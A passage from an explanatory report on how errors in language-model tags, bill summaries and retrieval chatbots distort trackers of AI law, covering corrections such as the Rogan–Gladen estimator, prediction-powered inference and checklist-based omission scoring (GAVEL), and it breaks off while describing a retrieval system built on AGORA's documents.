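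Models seem to over-apply labels outside law as well. In *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026), researchers had models label 288 files of instructions for AI coding agents. One model applied an average of 15.86 labels per file, compared with 14.62 in the human reference. The researchers suggest that a model may label the context an instruction implies as well as what the instruction explicitly does, much as happened with governance failure. That model's raw agreement with the human labels was 86.8%, which counts labels that both left out as agreement.

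*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Natural Language Processing in Legal Epidemiology Studies*, a paper about research on how laws affect health, argues that statutes suit automated coding because they often follow standard formats and repeat the same terms. This is probably true for questions such as whether a statute requires doctors to report a disease. For governance failure, however, the repeated terms led the model to wrong tags. A tracker's machine tags are therefore likely to be most accurate where a provision has distinctive wording, and least accurate where the tag depends on the provision's purpose.

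The wording of the prompt is another possible source of error. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) tests how prompt changes affect the labelling of social science texts, including congressional bills. One of its prompts describes the topic "Macroeconomics" with a long list of examples, from inflation to price controls. The topic's name alone doesn't make clear whether job retraining or tax enforcement belongs there. Trackers that publish machine tags should publish the prompts too, since users can't tell what a tag means without them.

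These comparisons all treat the human answer as correct, though human coders make mistakes too. If an annotator skims a 200-page defence bill and misses an AI provision on page 140, a model that finds it is marked wrong. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), a study of educational data, has an independent expert judge which coding is better when people and models disagree, without telling the expert who produced each one. The same test would suit governance failure. If the experts usually sided with the human coders, the model would be at fault, but if they were split, the main problem would be the definition.

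## How tagging errors change counts of what AI law covers

A study of hundreds of bills can tolerate a few wrong tags if the mistakes cancel out. But a model that over-applies a tag tends to do so across the whole collection, and each mistake raises the total. In September 2026, Hung and colleagues used totals of this kind to rank the sectors that federal AI policy neglects most.

### From tags to a ranking of gaps

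Hung and colleagues used MIT's machine-written labels to count how many of the study's 684 federal documents cover each of 24 risks and 14 sectors. The documents are bills, laws, orders and other policies whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. "Breadth" is the share of all documents that mention a risk or sector, and "depth" is the share of those documents that the model scored as covering it well. AI system security has the greatest breadth of any risk, at 49% (332 documents), but the model scored only 22% of those documents as covering it well. No risk has a depth above 50%.

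The researchers then compared these counts with expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three anonymous rounds in late 2025. The experts could see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. They rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5.

Hung and colleagues rescale the experts' rating of how vulnerable a sector is to a risk so that it runs from 0 to 1, then subtract the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. For example, the experts rated finance "extremely vulnerable" to fraud, which becomes a 1, and 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the gap is .80. They score each sector by squaring its 24 gaps, averaging them and taking the square root, which gives large gaps extra weight. A second score also takes depth into account.

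Finance has the largest gap on the first score, and finance and health care have the largest gaps on the second. Only 93 documents mention finance and 170 mention health care, while 415 mention national security. A legislator who saw these figures might well draft a bill on AI in banking.

Hung and colleagues warn against reading it that way. AGORA omits most of the general laws that already heavily regulate finance and health care. The study counts a narrow bill that never passed the same as a major executive order. The scores can only rank sectors, because a sector with the top rating would show a gap unless every document on the risk mentioned it. Hung and colleagues also want future studies to account for uncertainty in the machine labels in their final estimates.

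The paper's appendix swaps the definitions of "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" and the category for cyberattacks and weapons. This may be only a typesetting error. But if the model's counts follow the printed definitions, the 20% figure for fraud describes documents about weapons and cyberattacks, which would help explain why few of them mention banks.

### Estimating the true count

Two error rates determine how far a count is off. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model finds, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves untagged. The tagged documents are the true cases it found plus the non-cases it tagged by mistake:

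observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use this formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it in the same way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judgments by language models, with error rates estimated from items that people have labelled.

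Nobody has published the error rates of MIT's labels, so the examples here use assumed rates. The model tagged 267 of the 684 documents (39%) as covering "governance failure", the tag that MIT's researchers once warned readers not to rely on. Suppose the model's sensitivity for this tag is .95 and its specificity is .85. The true share would then be (.390 + .85 − 1) / (.95 + .85 − 1) = .30, or about 206 documents. Around 72 of the 267 tags would be wrong, and the model would have missed about 10 documents.

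Only 9 documents have the tag "multi-agent risks", meaning risks that arise when several AI systems interact. Suppose specificity is much better here, at .99, and sensitivity is again .95. The model would still wrongly tag about 1% of the documents that don't cover these risks, or 7, and the corrected count would be about 2.

The answers depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Tag | Tagged documents | Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected count |
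|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance failure | 267 | .95 | .95 | 259 |
| Governance failure | 267 | .95 | .85 | 206 |
| Governance failure | 267 | .95 | .75 | 137 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | .95 | 1 | 9 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | .95 | .99 | 2 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | .50 | 1 | 18 |

The last row illustrates that a count can also be too low. MIT warns about too many tags, so the count for governance failure is more likely to be too high, but there is no such evidence for multi-agent risks.

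Some assumptions give impossible results. With a specificity of .98, the model should have made about 14 false tags for multi-agent risks, but it made only 9 tags in total. The formula therefore gives a negative number of documents. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same correction in a study of scientific peer review, sets such results to zero. A negative result is also a sign that the assumed specificity is too low. Even if all 9 tags are wrong, the model correctly left the other 675 documents untagged, for a specificity of 98.7%.

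The formula can't help with "AI welfare and rights", which the model found in none of the 684 documents. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out, about a different automated classifier, that reweighting can't recover true cases from a tool that never flags anything. Searching the texts for a few obvious words would be a better check.

### Why rare tags suffer most

False tags come from documents that the tag doesn't apply to, which for a rare tag means nearly all documents. The table assumes that the model has a sensitivity and a specificity of .95 for each of three hypothetical tags.

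| True documents out of 684 | Documents the model tags | Share of its tags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 342 | 342 | 95% |
| 68 | 95 | 68% |
| 10 | 43 | 22% |

The common tag's total is exactly right because the false tags and the missed documents cancel out. The rarest tag's total is more than four times too high. The last column shows the chance that an applied tag is correct, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* calls the positive predictive value. It falls from 95% for the common tag to 22% for the rarest, even though the model is equally good at all three tags. A map with errors like these would make neglected risks look less neglected than they are.

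A larger dataset makes the wrong answer look more certain without correcting it, because the number of false tags grows with the number of documents. If the model wrongly tags 1% of irrelevant documents, it makes about 7 false tags in 684 documents and about 70 in 7,000. In the example, the true share for governance failure is 30%, but the usual calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 43%. With ten times as many documents and the same error rates, the interval would narrow to between 38% and 40%. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) simulated a similar problem in a regression. With labels that were 90% accurate, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

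### How errors reorder a ranking

If every tag had the same sensitivity and specificity, errors would change the totals but, apart from chance, not their order, because the formula would shrink every difference by the same factor. But the error rates almost certainly vary. A specificity of .85 produces about 100 false tags for a risk, and 14 of the 24 risks have fewer mentions than that, so the specificity for those tags must be higher than the governance failure example assumes.

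Governance failure ranks second of the 24 risks by breadth. If its true count is 206 and the other counts are correct, it drops below lack of robustness (261) and competitive dynamics (251) to fourth.

Depth of coverage could change even more. The model rated coverage as good in 107 of the 267 documents tagged with governance failure, or 40%. If the 72 assumed false tags were all on documents with only brief mentions, the real figure would be 107 out of 195, or 55%. That would contradict the paper's finding that no risk gets detailed treatment in more than half of the documents that mention it. If all 72 were among the 107 instead, the figure would fall to 35 out of 195, or 18%.

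The sector gaps depend on two sets of labels, and the model recognises some sectors more easily than others because it looks for their names. Suppose experts rate two sectors as extremely vulnerable to a risk, and 30% of documents on that risk mention the first sector while 25% mention the second. The true gaps are .70 and .75. If the model finds 70% of the mentions of the first sector and 95% of the mentions of the second, the measured gaps are .79 and .76, so the first sector wrongly appears more neglected than the second.

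The model could also over-tag sectors, a risk the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns about. The model found public administration in 392 documents, and that sector has one of the smallest gaps in breadth. Federal bills routinely give tasks to government agencies, so the model could easily apply that label too often.

The scoring method also gives a lot of influence to risks that few documents cover. It treats all 24 risks the same way in a sector's score, so the 9 documents on multi-agent risks can matter as much as the 332 on system security. Moving one of the 9 changes a sector's share by 11 percentage points. AI welfare has no documents, so the score treats each sector's whole vulnerability rating as a gap. But when Saeri and colleagues asked experts how severe that risk is, several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing rather than a judgment of the risk's importance.

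Hung and colleagues acknowledge both problems and reran the analysis without AI welfare. Finance kept the largest gap in breadth, though a few neighbouring sectors changed places. They also halved a constant in the second score that gives some credit for brief mentions. Health care and national security then swapped positions, which would remove health care from the paper's top two.

These checks change the formula but keep the labels fixed. A researcher could also test the labels by randomly changing some of them at plausible error rates, recomputing the ranking a thousand times and counting how often finance stays first. Finance would probably stay first in most runs. Even if the model missed a third of the documents that mention finance, the true total would be about 140, still below the 170 for health care. Health care's place near the top is much less secure.

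### Correcting counts with a hand-coded sample

A team can measure the error rates by drawing documents at random from the collection, having people code them without seeing the machine's tags, and comparing their tags with the machine's. The sample has to come from the same collection because the formula assumes that the error rates apply to the whole collection. Rates measured on state privacy bills may not hold for defence spending laws.

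The team could put the measured rates into the formula, but when sensitivity and specificity are both poor the denominator is close to zero, and the result becomes unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. It is simpler to measure how far off the model's share is in the sample and adjust the full count by that amount:

corrected share = model's share in all documents + (people's share in the sample − model's share in the sample)

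Suppose coders read 100 of the 684 documents. The model had tagged 40 of them for governance failure and the coders tag 31, so the model's share is 9 points too high. Subtracting 9 points from the model's 39% for all 684 documents gives 30%, or about 205 documents. If the coders rejected 11 of the model's tags and added 2 that it missed, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so the true count is probably between 160 and 250. An estimate from the 100 hand-coded documents alone would have a margin of about 8 points.

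This is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Its confidence intervals are valid however bad the model is, and a better model makes them narrower. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that can give the model's tags less weight when they are poor.

Design-based supervised learning, a method from Egami and colleagues, extends the same idea to regressions, such as a test of whether Democrats' bills are more likely to address discrimination. Each document gets a predicted label. If a person has also coded the document, the method adds to the prediction the difference between the human label and the prediction, divided by the document's chance of being selected for hand-coding. If one document in seven is hand-coded, each error the coders find counts seven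 times, to account for errors in the documents nobody coded. The researcher must know every document's chance of selection, and none can be zero.

Egami and colleagues tested a correction for labeling errors on 10,000 bills from the US Congress that trained coders had already sorted by topic. They used labels from GPT-3, which is much older than the models in use now. Regressions on the raw labels gave biased estimates. The corrected regressions had valid confidence intervals and, when half of the bills were on the topic, their errors were 14% smaller than those from hand-coded bills alone. With five examples in the model's prompt, the errors were 31% smaller. In another test, on misinformation, the model's labels were 78% accurate, and the share of misinformation estimated from them was off by 9 percentage points. With 100 hand labels, the typical error was 5.0 points using those labels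 alone and 4.3 after adding the model's, so most of the accuracy came from the hand labels.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, are more pessimistic about correction. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 models, and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups. Labels from the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. That figure averages the error rate when there was no real difference and the rate when the labels missed or reversed a real one. The best models were GPT-4o and others of its generation, and newer ones should do better. But accuracy gave only partial protection, and on one task labels with an F1 of .96 still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time.

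Mixing 100 hand labels with uncorrected machine labels produced false findings in 30% to 40% of the cases where there was no real difference. Using the 100 hand labels alone cut that to about 10%. Statistical correction also reduced false findings, in one version to the conventional 5%, but it missed many more real differences. With 1,000 hand labels, ignoring the model worked best on average. Hung and colleagues' whole collection has 684 documents, so a team with time to label 1,000 could code all of them by hand.

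The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Egami and colleagues measured how close estimates came to the truth, while Baumann and colleagues counted conclusions about whether results were statistically significant, which can change when an estimate barely moves. Closeness matters more for a count like Hung and colleagues', so correction is worth doing there. Baumann and colleagues' pessimistic results are a better guide for a claim that enacted laws mention finance less often than failed bills do.

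### What a sample costs and what it cannot fix

Most of the work is reading. Assuming two people each need an hour per document, 100 documents take 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work for one person. A coder who has read a document can answer all 38 questions about risks and sectors, so one sample is enough for the whole map. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with free software for planning how many hand labels a study needs.

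Checks on this scale seem uncommon. For a sister project that classifies AI incidents, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two expert reviewers on 10 incidents, which is far too few to correct a count.

Rare tags need a different sample, because 100 random documents would have about a one-in-four chance of including none of the 9 tagged for multi-agent risks. Coders should read all 9, which would take a day or two, plus a random sample of the rest. Egami and colleagues' method allows this as long as the team records each document's chance of selection. Documents that the model failed to tag are much harder to find. If coders read 100 untagged documents and found none about multi-agent risks, there could still be as many as 18 among the other 575, twice the number that the model tagged.

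Correcting a count with a hand-coded sample can't fix a badly defined tag, because the correction moves the total towards whatever the coders think the tag means. Suppose that strict coders apply "governance failure" to 10% of documents, and lenient ones, who count any provision for reviewing the rules, apply it to 35%. The corrected total would be about 68 documents with the strict coders and 239 with the lenient ones, and either would have a reasonably narrow confidence interval. Egami and colleagues list dependence on accurate hand labels as a limitation. Baumann and colleagues dropped items on which annotators disagreed, so their results don't cover cases where the definition is in doubt. The remedy is to have two people code the sample separately, publish their rate of disagreement, and rewrite the definition if that rate is high.

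Correcting a total also doesn't change the individual tags, so someone who uses the map to find laws on governance failure will still get the same 267 documents, including the wrongly tagged ones. Hand-coding AGORA's documents can't add the general banking and medical laws that AGORA leaves out. Those omissions may well distort the gaps for finance and health care more than the tagging errors do.

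## Tests of what models omit and distort when they summarize law

No public study gives an error rate for the summaries in a live tracker of AI law. The closest is an informal check of a commercial tracker that covers all kinds of bills. In 2024 the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the part of the Library of Congress that writes official summaries of federal bills, looked at examples of POLITICO Pro's machine summaries. The summaries "did not pass the test", according to FedScoop's *Congressional Research Service looking at AI for bill summaries*, which gives no figures. The rest of the evidence comes from trials in which officials or researchers generated and graded the summaries themselves.

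### The Library of Congress trial

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) has twelve analysts to summarise the bills on Congress.gov, and thousands of bills get their summary late or never. To clear the backlog, CRS tried six products based on language models on about 1,000 bills. Staff reviewed the 3,000 resulting summaries and found 3% of them, about 90, good enough to publish. CRS's director, Karen Donfried, gave these figures to a House committee in June 2026, according to *Mix and Match*, an article in First Branch Forecast, a newsletter about Congress. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) gives the share as "less than 3%".

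Some of the other 97% may have been accurate, because a summary also had to meet CRS's standards for coherence, relevance and objectivity, and could fail by dwelling on trivia. CRS summaries also explain how a bill would change existing law, which is hard for a model that has only the bill. CRS has not published how many summaries failed for each reason. It also hasn't reported how many of its analysts' own first drafts would pass the same review, so the trial doesn't compare models with people.

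The models were also old. Donfried's written testimony dates the testing to fiscal year 2024, which ended in September 2024, although FedScoop reports that it lasted two years. First Branch Forecast says CRS used the free versions of popular products, and asks whether newer ones would do better. They very likely would, but a single pass rate doesn't show by how much.

CRS has since turned to using AI for the steps around writing the summary. "Maybe AI can't help us produce a bill summary out of the gate," Donfried told the Committee on House Administration, according to the committee's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*. One idea is a tool that flags bills heading for a vote so analysts know about them. The service also plans to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot in fiscal year 2027. If CRS published its AI-generated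 summaries with the reviewers' reasons for rejecting them, outsiders could finally count omissions in machine summaries of real bills.

### Newer models on legislation

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five much newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One of its five datasets is EU legal acts in 24 languages. The others are Chinese fiction, popular science, news and academic talks. Three crowd workers rated each summary without knowing who or what had written it. Depending on the model, they ranked the human summary higher 66% to 90% of the time.

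The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' summaries on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness to the source. GPT-5.4 and Claude scored slightly higher than people for coherence, so a user who judges a summary by how well it reads could easily prefer the less complete one. The human summaries still scored higher on content when the researchers asked the models to reason step by step or correct their own drafts. They were also shorter relative to the source, so the models did not leave things out for lack of space.

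These averages pool all five datasets, so the gap for EU law alone may be larger or smaller. The raters were native speakers of each language but not necessarily lawyers, and a layperson could fail to notice that a summary had left out an exemption.

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, has tested models on a much larger set of actual bills. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) includes 3,269 federal bills and 1,237 from California in its tests. Ten large models scored between 82.5 and 90.0 out of 100 on legal summarisation. An AI judge gives that score for overall quality, so the score doesn't separate omissions from other faults.

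The test also seems too easy to distinguish strong models from weak ones. Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model, scored 89.4 for summarisation, slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.3. On a harder test of legal work in the same report, Gemma scored 34.2 and Opus 86.9. Tracker staff who chose a model by its summarisation score would learn very little about which model keeps the exceptions.

### How Gavel turns omission into a number

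*GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) is the most detailed public measurement of omissions in legal summaries. It tested 12 models' summaries of 100 American civil rights lawsuits, 83 of them filed in 2025. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a public website, already had a summary of each case by a legal expert, who typically spends one to four hours on the first version.

Gavel compares the two summaries using a checklist of 26 items that a case summary should include when they apply. Some are simple facts, such as the filing date and the judge's name. Others can have many parts, such as court rulings, settlement terms, or a court-appointed monitor's findings.

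A language model first goes through the expert's summary and lists what it gives for each item, then does the same for the machine summary. Next, a model compares the two lists. If an item has one value, a match earns 1, a partial match (where one version contains the other) earns 0.5, and a mismatch earns 0. If an item has several values, such as five rulings, the model pairs them up one by one. Adding up the results gives two scores:

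recall = matched values / all values in the expert's summary

precision = matched values / all values in the machine summary

Low recall indicates that the machine summary omits things the expert's includes, and low precision indicates that it contains things the expert's doesn't. The table shows the results for six of the models.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
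| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3% | 57.4% | 559 |
| GPT-5 | 58.1% | 54.7% | 943 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 66.6% | 476 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.6% | 62.4% | 586 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.4% | 63.3% | 712 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.8% | 64.7% | 270 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best balance of precision and recall, but it still missed almost half of what the experts had included, even though its instructions contained the checklist. For 10 of the 12 models, precision exceeded recall by about 10 points or more, and Dou and colleagues conclude that models omit more than they invent. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the exceptions. GPT-5 wrote more than the experts, who averaged 885 words, so it left out less but added more that they had not included. Length alone doesn't explain recall, because GPT-4.1 wrote more than either Gemini model and covered less.

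The conclusion about omission is probably right, but both of Gavel's scores compare machine summaries with expert summaries rather than with the court records. A true fact that the expert left out therefore lowers a model's precision, so the real rate of fabrication must be lower than the table suggests. A model also isn't penalized for omitting an important fact if the expert omitted it too.

The models that do the scoring also make mistakes. When Dou and colleagues had people extract checklists from long summaries, their agreement with each other was 83.6 on Gavel's 100-point scale. Five candidate scoring models agreed with the people at 62 to 72. A gap of two or three points between models in the table therefore means little, but a 20-point difference in recall is hard to explain by scoring errors.

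### Which items the models missed

The models did well on items with one answer and badly on items with many. Gemini 2.5 Pro's matching score was 0.97 out of 1 for filing dates and 0.80 for judges' names, but 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 for three settlement items. The five best models all scored above 0.6 on basic facts, between 0.4 and 0.5 on rulings and court orders, and below 0.2 on settlements, monitoring and related cases.

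Only 8 of the 100 cases had settlement terms, so the settlement figures rest on a small sample. The result is still worrying for readers of legal summaries, because a settlement determines what the defendant has to do. Someone who learned the filing date and the judge's name but not the settlement would have missed the outcome of the case.

Position may be part of the reason, since settlements and monitoring usually appear near the end of the record, whereas the parties' names recur throughout. But these items are also rare and complicated, and Gavel can't separate the effects of position, rarity and complexity. A cleaner test would put the same clause at the beginning, middle or end of a document and count how often summaries of each version include it. This would be easy to do with bills, where an exemption can appear beside the duty it limits or many pages later among the miscellaneous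 provisions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries were less complete for long cases than for short ones, but no less accurate as measured by precision. Dou and colleagues sorted the cases by length into five groups, from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process, each about three-quarters of an English word). Between the shortest and longest groups, the model's recall fell from 63.6% to 47.9%, while its precision rose from 63.4% to 68.1%.

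A simple cause is that Gemini's summaries grew little as the cases got longer. The experts' summaries averaged 470 words for the shortest cases and 1,339 for the longest, while Gemini's averaged 405 and 560. POLITICO Pro or BillTrack50 could have the same problem if they summarize both a two-page bill and a 300-page bill in one paragraph each.

Models can find much of what their summaries omit when they read in smaller pieces. Dou and colleagues had models go through each record in chunks of 16,000 tokens, updating the checklist after each one. Recall averaged 28 points higher than in the summaries of the five leading models, and 37 points higher for settlements. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the summaries have to be short. The chunk method also carried early mistakes forward and added many wrong values. But the results indicate that the models could often find the settlement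 if they had to look for it. A tracker could have its model first fill in a form with boxes for thresholds, exceptions and penalties, then write the summary from the form.

### How far court cases resemble bills

Bills are easier to summarise than Gavel's cases because a bill is a single text with numbered sections, while a lawsuit's record consists of many documents from opposing sides that contradict one another. Even Gavel's shortest cases run to roughly 24,000 words, several times the length of SB 53. The drop in recall on very long cases therefore matters mainly for budget and defence bills, which are long and often contain AI provisions.

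Bills are harder to summarize than cases in one respect, because leaving out a definition may make every sentence that relies on it misleading. A case summary that leaves out one ruling is still true about the others. Gavel gives each value the same weight, which suits a list of rulings better than a statute.

A checklist for AI bills would need different items: who must comply, which systems are covered, what the law requires and by when, what is exempt, who enforces it and with what penalties. It should also record whether each provision requires an action or only encourages it, a distinction AGORA's tags don't make. Even then, it would never cover everything. In 78% of the lawsuits, the expert's summary had facts that fit none of the 26 items, with an average of 6.8 such facts, which Dou and colleagues score separately.

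### Why omissions are harder to score than fabrications

A person can check a summary for fabrications by comparing each sentence with the law. There may be only five sentences, and each is either supported or not. To check for omissions, the person has to start from the law, which may have hundreds of provisions, and even a good summary must leave out nearly all of them. Someone has to decide which provisions matter, and a hospital's lawyer and a startup's founder would choose differently.

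Researchers can avoid this decision by scoring summaries automatically against a human-written one. The best-known score is ROUGE, which counts the words or short phrases that two summaries share. ROUGE-1, its simplest form, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both summaries.

The SB 53 summaries from the first section illustrate that ROUGE is nearly useless for detecting a missing condition. The sound summary has 37 words. The version without the computing threshold keeps 31 of them and adds none, so its score is 2 × 31 / (37 + 31) = .91. The table also includes a version that says the developer "may" publish a report, and an accurate paraphrase: "By launch day, companies must post online the basics about any AI model, new or heavily revised, whose training took over 10^26 operations, including what it is for and how its use is limited."

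The other two columns use Gavel's method with a five-item checklist: who must act, which models are covered, what triggers the duty, what the developer must do, and what the report contains.

| Version | ROUGE-1 | Checklist recall | Checklist precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Must" becomes "may" | .97 | 80% | 80% |
| Threshold missing | .91 | 80% | 100% |
| State approval instead of publication | .85 | 80% | 80% |
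| Invented jail term | .84 | 100% | 83% |
| Accurate paraphrase | .31 | 100% | 100% |

ROUGE ranks the five versions almost in reverse order. The version that turns a duty into an option scores highest, because it differs by a single word, and the only accurate version scores lowest. Liu and colleagues note that ROUGE and a related score, BERTScore, match human judgments less well when language models write the summaries. The checklist ranks the versions roughly correctly and also distinguishes the types of error, since only an omission lowers recall without adding anything false. But a summary that gets the law's scope wrong still scores 80%, which sounds decent, so a tracker should publish the results for each item as well as the total.

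Some researchers count missing facts instead of missing words. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) defines an omission as a factual detail that software recognises in the human summary but not in the machine one. That method might well catch a missing compute threshold such as 10^26, but probably not a missing "unless", which isn't a name, number or date.

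Human experts do better but are expensive. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), ten experts evaluated a system that answers questions about research papers, and all ten found incomplete answers without being asked to look for them. The worst omissions left answers that seemed plausible but were useless in practice. One answer about a method's limitations discussed computing costs at length but missed the limitation that caused them.

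### How qualifiers disappear

Work on scientific summaries describes more precisely how a model's wording broadens a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They checked whether the summaries turned a result about a specific group into a claim about people in general, changed the past tense to the present ("the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain"), or turned a description into a recommendation.

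DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B made broader claims than the original texts in 26% to 73% of their summaries. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones. Instructing the models to be accurate did not solve the problem, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. The newest of the ten models tested dates from early 2025, so that trend may not have continued.

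Each change has a counterpart in summaries of law. A duty on developers of models above a threshold becomes a duty on "AI developers". A bill that "would require" audits becomes a law that "requires" them. Further disclosure that is "encouraged, but not required" under SB 53 becomes mandatory. In each case the summary is shorter and reads more smoothly than an accurate one, which may be why models make these errors.

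Leaving out a qualifier usually does more damage in a summary of law than in a summary of science. If a trial included only adults over 50, the drug may still help someone who is 45, and the broader claim is just less certain. But a company whose largest training run used 10^25 operations has no duty under SB 53's transparency rule, however similar it is to a company that does. In a statute, changing "may" to "must" turns a permission into a duty, while in a scientific finding it only overstates confidence. Legislators also often add an "unless" clause to win the votes a bill needs, so a summary that drops the clause describes a bill that would not have passed.

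Peters and Chin-Yee did not test legal texts, so their percentages don't measure how often a tracker's summaries overgeneralise. Models might summarise statutes more accurately, because the qualifiers are explicit and can be copied, or less accurately, because there are so many qualifiers that any short summary has to drop most of them. Researchers could find out fairly easily by repeating the experiment with bills and the official summaries that legislatures publish.

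### Older trials and what has changed

Governments began testing machine summaries with much weaker models. *LaMandement* (Gesnouin, Tannier and colleagues, 2024) describes how the French government adapted LLaMA, an open model from Meta, to summarise amendments to bills. Officials used the adapted model on the 2024 finance bill, which drew about 5,400 amendments. The report's 94% figure is the share of amendments that simpler software automatically assigned to a department, so it doesn't measure the quality of the summaries. Summarising amendments is also easier than summarising bills, because an average amendment is about two pages long and each comes with its sponsor's explanation of its purpose.

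Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, compared Llama 2 70B with its own staff in early 2024. Both summarised five public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, and reviewers marked the summaries without knowing that some came from a machine. The staff's summaries earned 81% of the available marks and the model's earned 47%. Reviewers complained that the model's summaries missed nuance and context. The sample was very small, and the submissions were arguments about policy rather than law.

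Models of that period often couldn't read a whole legal document at once. Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh (2024), in *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models*, tested several on UK Supreme Court judgments averaging about 14,500 words. These models could handle only 4,096 tokens, including their own output, so the researchers had to split each judgment into pieces and summarise them separately. They found inconsistencies and hallucinations in the summaries and recommended that people check them. Several of their automatic measures tested whether names and numbers in the summary also appeared in the judgment, so those measures couldn't detect omissions.

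Current models can process almost any bill whole, so summaries now less often omit a clause because the model was not given it. The gap between models and people also seems to have narrowed. ASIC's staff led by 34 percentage points, while the human lead over newer models in Liu and colleagues' study was about 4% to 13% of the rating scale. The studies used different tasks, texts and raters, so this comparison is rough, but it is consistent with models now writing good summaries most of the time while still losing more of the content than a careful person would.

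### Checking for omissions at a tracker's scale

Trackers use models because they don't have enough human summaries, so methods that rely on human summaries are hard for them to use. Dou and colleagues therefore also tried to fill in the checklist directly from the court documents. Their best method had GPT-4.1 read the whole record and scored 46.9 against human-made checklists, while GPT-5 scored 72.2 when it worked from the expert summaries. An automatic checker that gets so much wrong would flag many good summaries and approve some bad ones, though bills are shorter than court records, and stronger models should do better.

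Medicine has a promising method for finding omissions in summaries. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that omissions are now the most common failure found in evaluations of machine-written summaries of patient records. The paper's software learned what doctors consider important from summaries that doctors wrote before language models came into wide use. It then looks for important material in a patient's record that the new summary lacks, at a cost of $0.03 to $0.13 per summary. At those prices, checking one summary for each of the 1,200 AI bills that MultiState counted in 2025 would cost $36 to $156.

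The Congressional Research Service's archive of human-written bill summaries would be a natural source of training data for a detector for legal summaries. But the detector would also reproduce the habits of the people who wrote them. If it were trained on documents like the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, which connects transparency reports only with large developers, it would have no basis for flagging a machine summary that left out smaller developers.

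## Tests of chatbots that answer questions about AI law

A tracker's staff can review a summary before publishing it, but nobody can check a chatbot's answer first, because the chatbot writes it when a user asks. The strongest chatbots now get about nine in ten test questions on the EU AI Act fully right. A much smaller model did considerably worse in a test on AGORA's documents, partly because the collection lacked some of the laws the questions were about.

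### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Most of these chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches passages from a collection and a language model answers from them. RTR, Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, runs a public chatbot of this kind on the EU AI Act and describes each step in *RAG Chatbot*.

Staff first divide the Act into passages, ideally of 500 to 1,000 characters each. A program called an embedding model converts every passage into a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the same program converts the question into a vector too. The software then compares the question with each passage:

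similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results, and the bottom line adjusts for the vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the closest possible match. In RTR's toy example, with two numbers per word, "cow" (.8, .4) and "sheep" (.9, .2) score .97, while "cow" and "rose" (.2, .9) score .63.

Finally, the software builds a prompt from the question, the most similar passages, and an instruction to answer only from those passages, and the model writes the answer.

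RTR found in early tests that searching by similarity alone can miss the definitions a provision depends on. Its staff recorded cross-references for each passage so that the software fetches those as well. A chatbot answering questions about SB 53 would need similar links to fetch the computing threshold along with the duty to publish a report.

### A test on AGORA's documents

Mathur and colleagues built their system on AGORA's 947 documents, which staff had already split into 7,893 segments. For each question, a search program called ColBERT fetches 20 segments and passes them to Mistral 7B, a small open model. To try to improve both parts, the researchers retrained ColBERT on examples of relevant and irrelevant segments, and Mistral on pairs of answers from which people had picked the better one.

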